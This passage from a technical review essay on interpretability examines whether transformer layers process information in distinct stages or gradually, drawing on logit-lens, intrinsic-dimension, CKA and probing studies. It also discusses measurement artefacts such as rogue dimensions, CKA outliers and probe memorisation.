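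Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements, some on all 16 models they studied, and proposed four stages. They call the first detokenization. A long word such as "refurbishments" reaches the network in several pieces, which the network has to put together before it can use the word's meaning. In early layers, attention goes mostly to the nearest preceding tokens. Lad and colleagues found one attention unit in an early layer of a Pythia model through which the last piece of a word draws mainly on the first. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) locate the process more precisely using activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into another to see which matter. They trace it for English in Llama2-7B to Layer 1, where attention brings in a signal from the earlier pieces and the feed-forward block combines it with the last piece's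 vector.

The second stage, feature engineering, runs to about the middle of the network. A linear probe gets better at detecting whether a word like "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences, and does best in the middle layers. But the logit lens still gives high-entropy distributions, with probability spread over many tokens. The representations contain information about meaning that the final classifier can't yet turn into a confident prediction.

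In the third stage, prediction ensembling, the entropy falls steadily and the lens's distribution approaches the final one. Lad and colleagues link this to "prediction neurons", which strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, and "suppression neurons", which strongly lower a few. Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds a fixed vector w to the hidden state, scaled by how active the neuron is, so the product Ww gives its direct effect on every token's score. Prediction neurons start to appear around the middle and are most common at about 85% of the depth. Lad and colleagues found that probes combining several prediction neurons could tell whether the next token ends in "-ing" better than any single neuron could.

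The last stage is residual sharpening. Prediction neurons become rarer over roughly the final 10% of layers, suppression neurons outnumber them, and the feed-forward blocks add longer vectors. To test whether late layers make the output distribution more concentrated, Lad and colleagues ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating blocks from the second half lowered the entropy of the final output, and repeating layers at 80–90% of the depth improved benchmark scores.

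The damage experiments alone don't reveal four stages. The proposed boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling lies in the region where models tolerate both deletions and swaps, so the evidence for it comes mainly from the lens and the neuron counts. These are not independent, because both use the unembedding matrix W. If the earlier layers represented their predictions in other coordinates, the lens would still show high entropy and the count would still find few prediction neurons. CKA, which doesn't use W, does show blocks of similar layers in several models. Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis, with approximate boundaries and possible overlap within a single layer.

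### A detour through English

The case for distinct stages is stronger when predictions move first toward one answer and then toward another. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2, whose training data was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as *fleur* ("flower"), with its translation left blank. They chose words whose Chinese and English versions are each a single token, so the logit lens gives a probability for each version at every layer. They avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to match the model's final output, and that training could have removed any trace of English.

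In the first half of the network, neither the English nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply and then declined, and the Chinese word became the more likely of the two in the last few layers. The pattern appeared in all three sizes of Llama-2, on translation and on a fill-in-the-blank task, and with German, French and Russian in place of Chinese. It was weaker when the model only had to repeat a word, and when that word was Chinese, the probabilities of the two versions rose together.

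Wendler and colleagues also measured how far the hidden state points toward token vectors in general, using a quantity they call token energy:

E² = (mean squared cosine between h and the rows of W) / (mean squared cosine among the rows of W)

A state as close to the rows as they are to one another would score 100%. For translation into Chinese in the 80-layer model, the measurements fall into three phases:

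| Layers | Entropy of the lens's distribution | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

(Equal probabilities for all 32,000 tokens would give about 15 bits.)

Wendler and colleagues propose that the state passes from an input space through a "concept space" to an output space, rather than that the model translates into English and then into Chinese. In their account, concepts lie closer to English tokens than to Chinese ones because so much of the training text was English. The low token energy fits this reading. It means that most of the state points in directions that hardly affect the token scores, and these directions could hold context or the target language. But the concept space is an interpretation, and they say they understand little of its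 structure.

A straight path can produce the same detour, with three apparent phases. Along a straight line, each token's score changes at a constant rate (leaving normalisation aside), but the softmax can turn these steady changes into abrupt changes in probability. Suppose the English word's score goes from 4 to 16, the Chinese word's from −4 to 18, and the other 31,998 tokens stay at 0. At the start, no token has a probability above 0.2%. After 65% of the path, the English word has a probability of 68% and the Chinese word 15%. The two are equal 80% of the way along the path, and the Chinese word finishes with 88%.

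This explanation requires an odd starting point. If all scores started equal, the final winner would lead throughout, so in the example English has to start 8 points ahead of Chinese. But every translation prompt ends with the same quotation mark, so the last token starts from the same vector whatever word is being translated. The head start would therefore have to be a large general preference for English words. The token energy is also difficult to explain this way, because it involves no softmax and stays flat for 70 layers before rising. If the vectors get longer, a straight path at constant speed should change direction mostly in the early layers.

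### The rise and fall of intrinsic dimension

A third line of evidence comes from intrinsic dimension (ID), which can be measured without using the final layer or the final classifier. The ID of a set of hidden states is the smallest number of coordinates that describes them locally without much loss. It can be far smaller than the length of the vectors, just as two numbers are enough to identify a point on a crumpled sheet of paper that takes up three-dimensional space.

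Researchers estimate it from distances between neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows like r^d, so when d is large, a point's second-nearest neighbour is barely farther away than its nearest. If μ is the ratio of the second distance to the first, the maximum-likelihood estimate from N points is

d = N / Σ ln μ

*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) applied this estimator to transformers trained on protein sequences and on images. In the protein models, the ID climbed to between 20 and 32 in roughly the first third of the layers, with higher peaks in larger models. It then fell to a long plateau between 5 and 7, and rose again near the output. In the image models, the ID also peaked early, at 25 to 32. In the two larger image models, it then fell to a minimum of about 22 at around 40%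 of the depth and rose to a second, shallower peak.

In the protein models, a protein's nearest neighbours also changed faster in the early layers than on the plateau. Each layer in the first 40% of the network replaced about half of them, while adjacent layers on the plateau of the larger models shared over 90%. Distantly related proteins were most often neighbours on the plateau, and in the image models, pictures of the same class were most often neighbours around the minimum. Valeriani and colleagues compare the network to an autoencoder, which compresses its input into an abstract form and then reconstructs it. They also report that the abstract information emerges gradually as the ID falls, and that the rate at which neighbours change shifts less abruptly in the image models.

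*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) measured the intrinsic dimension (ID) of the last token's hidden state in five language models, each with 32 layers and hidden states of 4096 numbers. It used 20-word sequences from three text collections and a related estimator that compares more distant neighbours. The ID was in the tens. In four models, the main peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. When the words were shuffled, the ID stayed low in all layers, and an untrained model had no peak.

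What probes could recover also changed around the peak. Information about the input's length began to disappear at or just before the start of the peak, and probes were generally most accurate at detecting swapped words or incoherent sentences within it. Cheng and colleagues conclude that processing "does not gradually refine representations" but goes through a phase transition. Models whose peak started earlier also predicted text better (a rank correlation of 0.65), but this is based on 15 combinations of model and text collection, with only five models. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, found that the first phase occupies fewer layers as training goes on, so the boundary is at least partly learned.

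The two groups interpret the peak differently. Valeriani and colleagues place the most abstract information in the low-dimensional region after the peak, while Cheng and colleagues think it first appears at the peak. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the difference is partly due to method, because Valeriani and colleagues, in their earlier study, averaged over tokens and looked for meaning in nearest neighbours, while they themselves used the last token and trained classifiers.

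ID estimates also depend on how many different words are in the sample. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) found that nouns had a higher ID than prepositions at nearly every layer of one model, but the order reversed when they limited each group to 25 different words with 400 examples each. The estimate reflects the variety of contexts for one word if a hidden state's nearest neighbours come from that same word, and the variety of the vocabulary if they don't. With N samples spread evenly over n words and an estimator that uses k neighbours, the switch from the first case to the second begins as n rises past N/k, or about 78 words for 10,000 samples and 128 neighbours.

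The same estimator may also measure partly different things in early and late layers. In the early and middle layers of Osman and colleagues' main model, when a neighbourhood was the size of a word's own cluster, nearly all the examples in it were of that word. In the last layers, their share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied sets. Osman and colleagues also cite work by Schulte and Rügamer from 2026 showing that common estimators don't track the true ID of neural representations. Still, shuffled text has the same word frequencies as the original, so the variety of words alone can't explain why Cheng and colleagues found a peak for the original text but not for the shuffled text.

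A peak alone doesn't rule out a straight path either. Suppose the first and last states each vary along 10 dimensions, independently of one another. Any weighted average of the two varies along 20, so a straight line between them has a higher dimension in the middle than at either end. But if the path were straight, the middle layers should still reflect which inputs were close together at the start. Cheng and colleagues found that around the peak, a state's nearest neighbour gave the least information about neighbours in the first layer, so the network seems to do more there than blend the first and last states.

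### Phases in the shape of the path

Pandey and colleagues, whose turning angles came up earlier, derive phases from the path of the hidden state alone. With v(ℓ) = h(ℓ) − h(ℓ−1) for the step into layer ℓ, their main measures are

path length = Σ ‖v(ℓ)‖

turning angle = arccos( v(ℓ) · v(ℓ+1) / (‖v(ℓ)‖ ‖v(ℓ+1)‖) )

adjacent-layer cosine = h(ℓ) · h(ℓ+1) / (‖h(ℓ)‖ ‖h(ℓ+1)‖)

The turning angle compares successive steps from one layer to the next, while the adjacent-layer cosine compares the states themselves. If the steps are small relative to the state vector, they can zigzag while the vector keeps nearly the same direction.

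They divide the layers of GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5 into encoding, elaboration and output preparation phases. In GPT-2, the cosine similarity between adjacent layers is 0.35–0.55 in the first phase, 0.70–0.85 in the second and 0.60–0.70 in the third, so the representation turns by about 57–70, 32–46 and 46–53 degrees per layer. In untrained networks the cosine stays above 0.92 at every layer, so the pattern comes from training.

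The path also depends on the prompt. Reasoning prompts had the longest paths, and their paths turned through larger angles than those for changes of wording. In the abstract, analogies have the same range of angles as reasoning, 0.71–0.83 radians, but in the detailed results their range is lower, 0.54–0.61.

The evidence for three phases is weaker than the evidence for a difference between prompts. Pandey and colleagues place the boundaries at exactly one quarter and three quarters of the depth in every model, and don't describe a way to find them from the data. The turning angle is largest between about 20% and 45% of the depth, a range that includes the first boundary. The prompts were only 5 to 15 tokens long, and the largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. Averaging over tokens could also hide different paths for different words. The caption of a figure about ambiguous words contains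 the phrase "mock data", which is another reason to wait for a replication.

### Why training might produce an encoder and a decoder

These studies describe stages without explaining why training would create them. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) investigates that question using artificial grammars. Each sentence starts as a single root symbol. A rule replaces it with two or three symbols, further rules replace each of those, and after three rounds the symbols are the words. A small GPT-2-style transformer is given all the words but the last and must predict the last one. Even when every symbol splits in three, the grammar allows about 10^16 sentences, which is too many to memorise.

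The best possible solution is the inside–outside algorithm. Its inside pass works upward from the words, calculating how likely each hidden symbol is to have produced each stretch of the sentence. Its outside pass works down from the root, using the rest of the sentence to correct these local estimates. The correction matters because a quarter of all possible pairs and triples are legal in Parley's grammar, so plausible groups often occur by chance.

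During training, the loss fell in steps, with plateaus at values that Parley could calculate in advance. Early on, the network relied on the last few words and used only its first layers. Later, probes found the most abstract symbols in the middle layers, while the second half of the network refined the prediction.

This suggests that the order arises because the network needs information from high in the tree to predict the word, and can't work that out before the lower levels. Natural language may impose a similar order, but its structure is much less tidy than a grammar with three levels and eight symbols at each. The steps in the loss occur over training time, so they don't imply sharp boundaries between layers. Parley describes progressive refinement within the second half.

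### Does a stage need a sharp boundary?

If there were sharp boundaries that applied to transformers in general, different measurements should find them in the same places. They agree only partly:

| Study | Evidence | Approximate boundaries, as a share of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | damage, logit lens, neuron types | first few layers, 50%, 90% |
| Wendler and colleagues | logit lens, token energy | 50%, 88% |
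| Valeriani and colleagues | ID of proteins and images | 33–40%, near the output |
| Cheng and colleagues | ID of text | 20%, 60% (OPT: 53%, 72%) |
| Pandey and colleagues | adjacent-layer cosine | 25%, 75% |

The first two studies, which both use the logit lens, match most closely. The Jacobian lens also shows early, middle and late regimes, but it uses the same final classifier.

Layers can differ in function without a sharp boundary between them. For example, prediction neurons might become common gradually over ten layers. "Phase transition" is a stronger claim, and a peak with a gradual rise and fall doesn't establish it. A more direct test would move a layer several places within a supposed stage, then move it equally far across a boundary. If the stages are real, the second move should reduce performance more. Swapping neighbouring layers is too small a change to show this.

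A gradualist can describe many of the same curves as one continuous path whose steps are large at first, small in the middle and larger again at the end, often with a jump at the last layer. On this description, the softmax makes some smooth changes look sudden. The gradual description works less well for the detour through English and for the network's dependence on its first layer.

The stage view also allows for plenty of refinement. Lad and colleagues describe the features of their second stage as iteratively refined, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that layers after the peak refine the prediction. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the first half of the network already moves the state toward the answer or first builds a description of the input that later layers turn into an answer.

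## The view that the curves partly reflect the measuring tools

Gradualists and defenders of distinct stages argue mostly about the shapes of curves. Sceptics ask how much of each shape comes from the network and how much from the measuring tool. A few large values in a vector can determine a cosine, a few unusual inputs can determine a CKA score, and a probe can learn a task from its own training data. The logit lens is biased toward certain tokens. People who use these tools have replied to these criticisms, some more convincingly than others.

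### A few very large coordinates

The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a dot product of 10,000 and each has a squared length of 10,001, so their cosine similarity is 0.9999. Without the first coordinate, they are at right angles and their cosine similarity is 0. If the first coordinate is irrelevant to the comparison, including it makes two completely different vectors look almost identical.

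In some language models, even unrelated words have hidden states that point in nearly the same direction. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared randomly chosen words in a 12-layer GPT-2. The average cosine between their hidden states was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer. It would be 0 if the states pointed evenly in all directions. When two unrelated words have a cosine of 0.99, a cosine of 0.95 between two uses of "dog" means the uses are unusually different. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the average for random words at each layer. For cosine alignment, a similar baseline is the cosine between an input's early state and the final state of a different input.

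Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced this shared direction to single coordinates. The cosine of u and v is a sum in which coordinate i contributes

u(i) v(i) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

so they could work out each coordinate's share. They studied four 12-layer language models with 768 coordinates per state. In GPT-2's last layer, one coordinate supplied 76% of the average cosine between random words, and three supplied 97%. In layer 11 of XLNet, one coordinate supplied more than 99%. They call these coordinates rogue dimensions.

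Rogue dimensions raise the cosines and also affect which pairs of words are most similar, which they wouldn't do if they had the same value for every word. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed three coordinates from GPT-2's last layer, the new cosines explained only 23% of the variance in the old ones. When they removed one coordinate from XLNet's last layer, the figure was 3%. Yet setting the rogue dimensions to zero in the last layer of either model hardly changed its predictions.

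### When subtracting the mean is enough

Subtracting the mean removes a coordinate that is large but constant. It does not help when the coordinate is large and variable. Suppose a layer has four states:

A = (100, 1, 0), B = (100, 0, 1), C = (−100, 1, 0), D = (−100, 0, 1)

The mean is (0, 0.5, 0.5), and after subtracting it the cosine of A and B is still 0.9999. A and C, which differ only in the first coordinate, have a cosine of −0.9999. Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which is 100 for the first and 0.5 for the others. A becomes (1, 1, −1), B becomes (1, −1, 1) and C becomes (−1, 1, −1). The cosine of A and B is now −0.33 and that of A and C is 0.33, so A is now closer to C than to B.

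Timkey and van Schijndel tested both corrections against human ratings of how similar words are. Subtracting the mean helped in most models but failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates vary enormously. Standardising worked there too. The raw cosines agreed poorly with the ratings in the last layers, and earlier researchers had taken this as a sign that those layers specialise in the training task. After standardising, the late layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones, or better, so in this case the apparent late stage of specialisation came from the measure.

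Standardising has drawbacks too. It magnifies coordinates that barely vary, and it stretches each layer differently, which can itself change the angle between two layers. Conclusions about cosine alignment are safest when they hold both with and without standardising.

### One token with an enormous vector

Large values can also be concentrated in one token. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such "massive activations" as pervasive and traces them to a single channel in the input to one feed-forward block. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that the first token's vector typically becomes 1,000 to 10,000 times longer somewhere in layers 0 to 5. At the same point, the hidden states come to occupy far fewer directions, by one measure.

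That measure treats the tokens' states as the rows of a matrix. It is the entropy of the matrix's squared singular values after each is divided by their sum. Suppose 100 tokens have states of length 1, all at right angles. The entropy is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. If the first token's vector grows to length 1,000, the entropy drops to about 0.002 bits, although the other 99 states have not changed. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind and show that it is nearly exact in the middle layers of a Pythia model.

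They still think the stages are real. When they removed the first feed-forward block's update to the first token in LLaMA3 8B, the entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. The model also lost its attention sinks, which are heads that put much of their attention on the first token. The share of such heads in the affected layers fell from 85–100% to zero. Since the first token adds almost nothing to these heads' output, they argue that attending to it stops tokens from mixing. They place this phase between about 20% and 85% of the model's depth.

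An outlier can therefore have a function, so deleting it as noise would be a mistake. But the change in attention is better evidence for a stage than the drop in entropy, which follows from the length of one vector.

The same token can also distort averages over tokens. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B the token's state stays nearly fixed across later layers and different inputs. If its vector is 1,000 times longer than the others, the mean over a ten-token prompt is almost entirely that token, and the cosine between neighbouring layers will be close to 1. Pandey and colleagues averaged over tokens, but their cosines of 0.70–0.85 in the middle of GPT-2 are too low to be explained by one nearly fixed token.

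### Small turns with large effects

A high cosine between a layer's input and output, even if measured accurately, doesn't show that the layer is unimportant. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) classes layers as "idle" when this cosine exceeds 0.95, which means the layer turns its input by less than about 18 degrees. But Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* that removing the layer with the smallest turn can reduce a transformer's accuracy from perfect to zero, however small that turn is. This can happen when later layers amplify the small change, while the other layers make large changes in directions that don't affect the answer.

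Layer 16 of the language model OLMo changes the direction of the hidden state very little, but removing that layer reduced accuracy by an average of 66% over ten datasets. Across the middle layers of three models, the size of the change in direction correlated with the accuracy lost at 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. Hinostroza and colleagues also report that cosine gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. Matching the exact rank is a strict test, since a random ranking of 28 layers would be wrong 96.4% of the time, but cosine barely beat chance.

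This view undermines the claim that a small change in a representation's direction is a small refinement, but it doesn't refute the finding that middle layers change the direction only slightly.

### What can move a CKA score

CKA's weak point is unusual inputs. Its denominator includes the squared dot products between all pairs of states, so an input ten times as far from the mean as the others contributes 10,000 times as much through its product with itself. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out the consequences. They copy a set of hidden states and shift some of the points in the copy by a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

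ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) · √D

Here S is the smaller of the two groups (shifted or unshifted), taken from the original centred states, and ρ is its share of the inputs. D is the effective dimension, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal directions. For one outlier among 10,000 inputs, the first factor is 0.0001, so the score will usually be near zero.

In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, shifting the last-layer states of one class without crossing the boundaries between classes lowered CKA to nearly zero. A single linear classifier could still sort both the original and the shifted states with over 90% accuracy. Moving the state of one image out of 10,000 also lowered CKA drastically, but it had to move a long way.

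They also retrained the classifier to produce chosen patterns of CKA between its layers, including pictures of a carrot and a Christmas tree in the grid of scores. Its accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.4% with the first and last layers made similar, 85.5% with all layers made similar, and 85.4% with all layers made dissimilar.

Nguyen and colleagues (2022), cited by Davari and colleagues, found that blocks of similar late layers in large networks came from a few dominant data points. This matters for the stage view because Lad and colleagues count blocks in CKA maps as support for their stages. Leaving out the inputs with the longest vectors could test whether a few tokens produce those blocks.

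Defenders of CKA can say that such large shifts are uncommon, and Davari and colleagues agree that many applications may not encounter them. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) derives a bound on how much a small disturbance can lower CKA. The bound is proportional to the square of the disturbance's size, so halving the disturbance reduces the bound to a quarter. It covers slight noise in every input, but not a single input that moves very far.

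Harvey and Lipshutz (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, defend CKA by showing that it measures how well the best linear readouts from two sets of states agree, averaged over many possible tasks. Shifting a whole class can then legitimately lower the score, since it changes the readouts for tasks other than the network's own. But under this interpretation, a rising CKA curve does not show progress toward the network's particular answer.

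CKA also has a chance level that depends on the sample. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the standard score approaches 1 even for unrelated random data when features greatly outnumber inputs. For two unrelated Gaussian samples with n inputs and effective dimension D, the score is about D/(D + n). With 1,000 inputs, it is about 0.80 if 4,096 coordinates vary equally and independently (D = 4,096), and about 0.20 if D is 245.

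*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes measuring the chance level by shuffling how inputs in the two sets are paired. It attributes inflated scores partly to the width of the networks. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues in response that the chance level of CKA depends on effective dimension instead of width, and its formula matched the shuffled scores with median errors below 0.1%. Effective dimension can vary from layer to layer, so the chance level can too.

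The choice between averaging over tokens and keeping them separate also matters. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) used CKA to decide which layers of a language model to merge. The compressed models performed better with averaging for Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, but keeping tokens separate worked better for Mistral-7B, where 5% of the positions held 68.4% of the variance across positions.

### What the probe learns for itself

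Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried to separate what a layer holds from what the probe learns in training. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, but a probe can memorise them word by word and get many right in testing, because most test words also occur in the training data. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

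| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 points on the random one. On a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the large nonlinear probe scored higher with random rules (93.0%) than with real grammar (92.3%).

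Ranking the layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but it was less selective on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which is a strong clue to its part of speech.

### Counting bits instead of errors

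Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs. Suppose Alice knows the hidden states and their labels, Bob knows only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first 0.1% of them with no help from the states, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block, and they repeat this until Bob has everything. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so 0.5 costs one bit and 0.99 costs about 0.014. The total is

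t log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | hidden state)

where t is the size of the first block and the sum covers all later labels. A layer gets a short description if a probe can learn the rule from few examples.

On ELMo's input layer, a nonlinear probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the description length was longer for the random tags (302 kilobits) than for the real ones (173). Description length also varied less than accuracy between random seeds. With one seed, the probe was more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.48% to 97.31%), and with another it was more accurate on the second (97.48% to 97.38%). With both seeds, the description length was about 96 kilobits for the first layer and 115 for the second.

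So ELMo's first layer scores better on description length, while its second scores better on selectivity. A layer's selectivity is lower when word identity is easy to read from it. Its description length improves with any information that makes the label easy to learn, including word identity. Selectivity is therefore more relevant to whether the layer represents grammar apart from vocabulary, but it isn't a pure measure of the probe's own contribution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this objection after finding that a control task ranked its new method as the least selective, when another test had ranked it as the most selective. A probe can easily memorise a random tag for each word only if the hidden state identifies the word, so selectivity also depends on the layer.

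### Do controlled probes rank layers fairly?

Researchers usually defend these curves by pointing out that they compare layers with the same kind of probe, so whatever the probe adds should largely cancel out. This defence works best for linear probes, and recent results support caution about larger ones. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained 1,272 nonlinear probes, each with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. Of the 591 that fitted their training data well, 426 had only memorised it and failed on new inputs.

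Researchers can adapt controls to test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from earlier positions, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. To control for this, the paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 and 0.263 respectively on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.

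Shuffling labels across all examples is a weaker check. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a probe trained on such labels had an accuracy of 0.4875, close to chance. This is some evidence against leaks between training and test data, but a probe that relied entirely on recognising words would also pass this check. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) avoids the problem by testing linear probes on words absent from the training set, and argues that this makes a control task unnecessary.

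How far does the defence extend to the shape of a curve? *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports selectivity for inflection, the grammatical form of a word, in German text. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Depth | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.289 | 0.446 | 0.577 | 0.582 | 0.599 |
| Nonlinear probe | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.457 | 0.492 | 0.604 |

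The linear and nonlinear probes rank the layers in the same order, apart from a tie at the start, but their curves have different shapes. The linear curve rises early and levels off halfway through the network, while the nonlinear curve starts flat and rises again in the last quarter. A reader could take the linear curve as evidence that processing is completed early and the nonlinear curve as evidence of a late stage. It is therefore safer to rank layers than to draw conclusions from where a curve bends.

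Regularisation, which penalises large weights, can also favour some layers over others. If one layer's vectors are ten times longer than another's, its probe needs weights only a tenth as large to make the same decision and incurs a hundredth of the penalty. Hidden states usually get longer with depth, so a fixed penalty gives later layers an advantage unless researchers first rescale the states.

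### Controls for a curve over depth

Some recent studies already publish controls for every layer. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) plots probe accuracy next to results from shuffled labels, from hidden states randomly compressed to 64 numbers, and from the text's character sequences alone. The last of these shows how much a classifier could predict without the network. For all three kinds of curve, a reasonable minimum would be:

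| Curve | Controls at each layer | Error they would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine alignment | subtract the mean; repeat with standardised coordinates and without tokens that have massive activations; compare with another input's final state | similarity that comes from a few coordinates, one token or a direction shared by all inputs |
| CKA | shuffle the pairing of inputs; use the debiased score; repeat without the most extreme inputs | a chance level that changes with depth, or a block produced by a few inputs |
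| Linear probe | rescale the states; use several random seeds; add a control task or test on unseen words; compare with a classifier that sees only the input | memorised words, unequal regularisation, or differences smaller than the variation between runs |

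## At which layer classes become linearly decodable

Researchers have found that a linear probe's accuracy can rise slightly at every layer up to the last, as expected if each layer moves the hidden state a little closer to the answer. They have also found that it can level off or fall partway through, which could happen if the layers form stages. Both patterns sometimes occur in the same network, and which one appears seems to depend largely on the labels the probe is trained to predict.

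### Sixteen blocks of an image classifier

Alain and Bengio wanted to know whether the blocks of a residual network repeat one operation, refining the representation a little each time, or whether the representation changes more fundamentally at some points. They probed a trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 16 residual blocks. A more fundamental change could plausibly occur at the three points where this network shrinks its grid and lengthens its vectors. For each block, they averaged the vectors over the grid and trained a probe to predict the 1000 ImageNet classes. The table gives the share of validation images that each probe misclassified.

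| Length of the vectors | Probe error after each block, in order |
|---|---|
| 256 | 0.94, 0.89, 0.88 |
| 512 | 0.87, 0.82, 0.79, 0.76 |
| 1024 | 0.77, 0.69, 0.67, 0.62, 0.57, 0.51 |
| 2048 | 0.41, 0.39, 0.31 |

A probe on the input had an error of 0.99. The error fell at every block except the one at the second change of resolution, where it rose from 0.76 to 0.77. At the third change it fell by 0.10, the largest drop in the network, so the changes of resolution had no consistent effect. The error fell by 0.46 over the last eight blocks, about twice the drop of 0.22 over the first eight.

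The set-up probably favoured the later probes. They used up to eight times as many features, and averaging over the grid removes information about where things are, which may matter more in early layers. But the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across the six blocks with vectors of length 1024, where the grid size was also constant. Alain and Bengio saw the same steady improvement in Inception v3, a different convolutional classifier, using 1000 randomly chosen features for each probe.

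The loss depends only on the last layer's output, so any linear separation of the classes in earlier layers is a by-product of training. Alain and Bengio did not settle the cause, but suggested a possible connection to the work of Jastrzębski and colleagues on iterative inference.

Probe error can fall across layers without any learning. In a small convolutional network for MNIST digits, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers before any training, with the largest drop at the first ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Layers also do not always improve the probe's accuracy. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network with a connection that bypassed the first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes detected no useful signal in the bypassed half.

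### Why a probe can improve while information shrinks

For a layer that computes h(2) from h(1) alone, the data processing inequality is

I(y; h(2)) ≤ I(y; h(1))

where y is any label and I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one variable gives about another. A linear probe, however, can use only the information that a weighted sum can extract, and this part can grow while the total shrinks.

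Suppose the input is two numbers, a and b, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is "same" if a = b and "different" otherwise. The layer computes ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(−a − b).

| Input (a, b) | Label | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | same | (2, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | same | (0, 2) |
| (1, −1) | different | (0, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | different | (0, 0) |

In the input space, the two "same" points lie at opposite corners of a square. No straight line separates them from the other two, so a linear rule gets at most three of the four cases right. After the layer, the two numbers add up to 2 for "same" and 0 for "different", and a linear probe gets every case right. The layer has also lost information, because two of the four inputs now have the same hidden state. Information about the input has dropped from 2 bits to 1.5, but information about the label is still 1 bit.

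The ReLU is essential here because a purely linear step, such as a convolution, can't improve the best possible linear probe. Any linear rule on the step's output is also a linear rule on its input. A trained probe may still do better on new data if the step makes the rule easier to learn. This fits the untrained MNIST network, where the first ReLU helped most.

By the same reasoning, a probe's accuracy can fall from one layer to the next. A layer can merge points with different labels, as this one would if the label were the value of a. Training discourages merging these points only when the network's output depends on the label. Otherwise, merging them may not affect the loss.

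### Networks that separate their classes early

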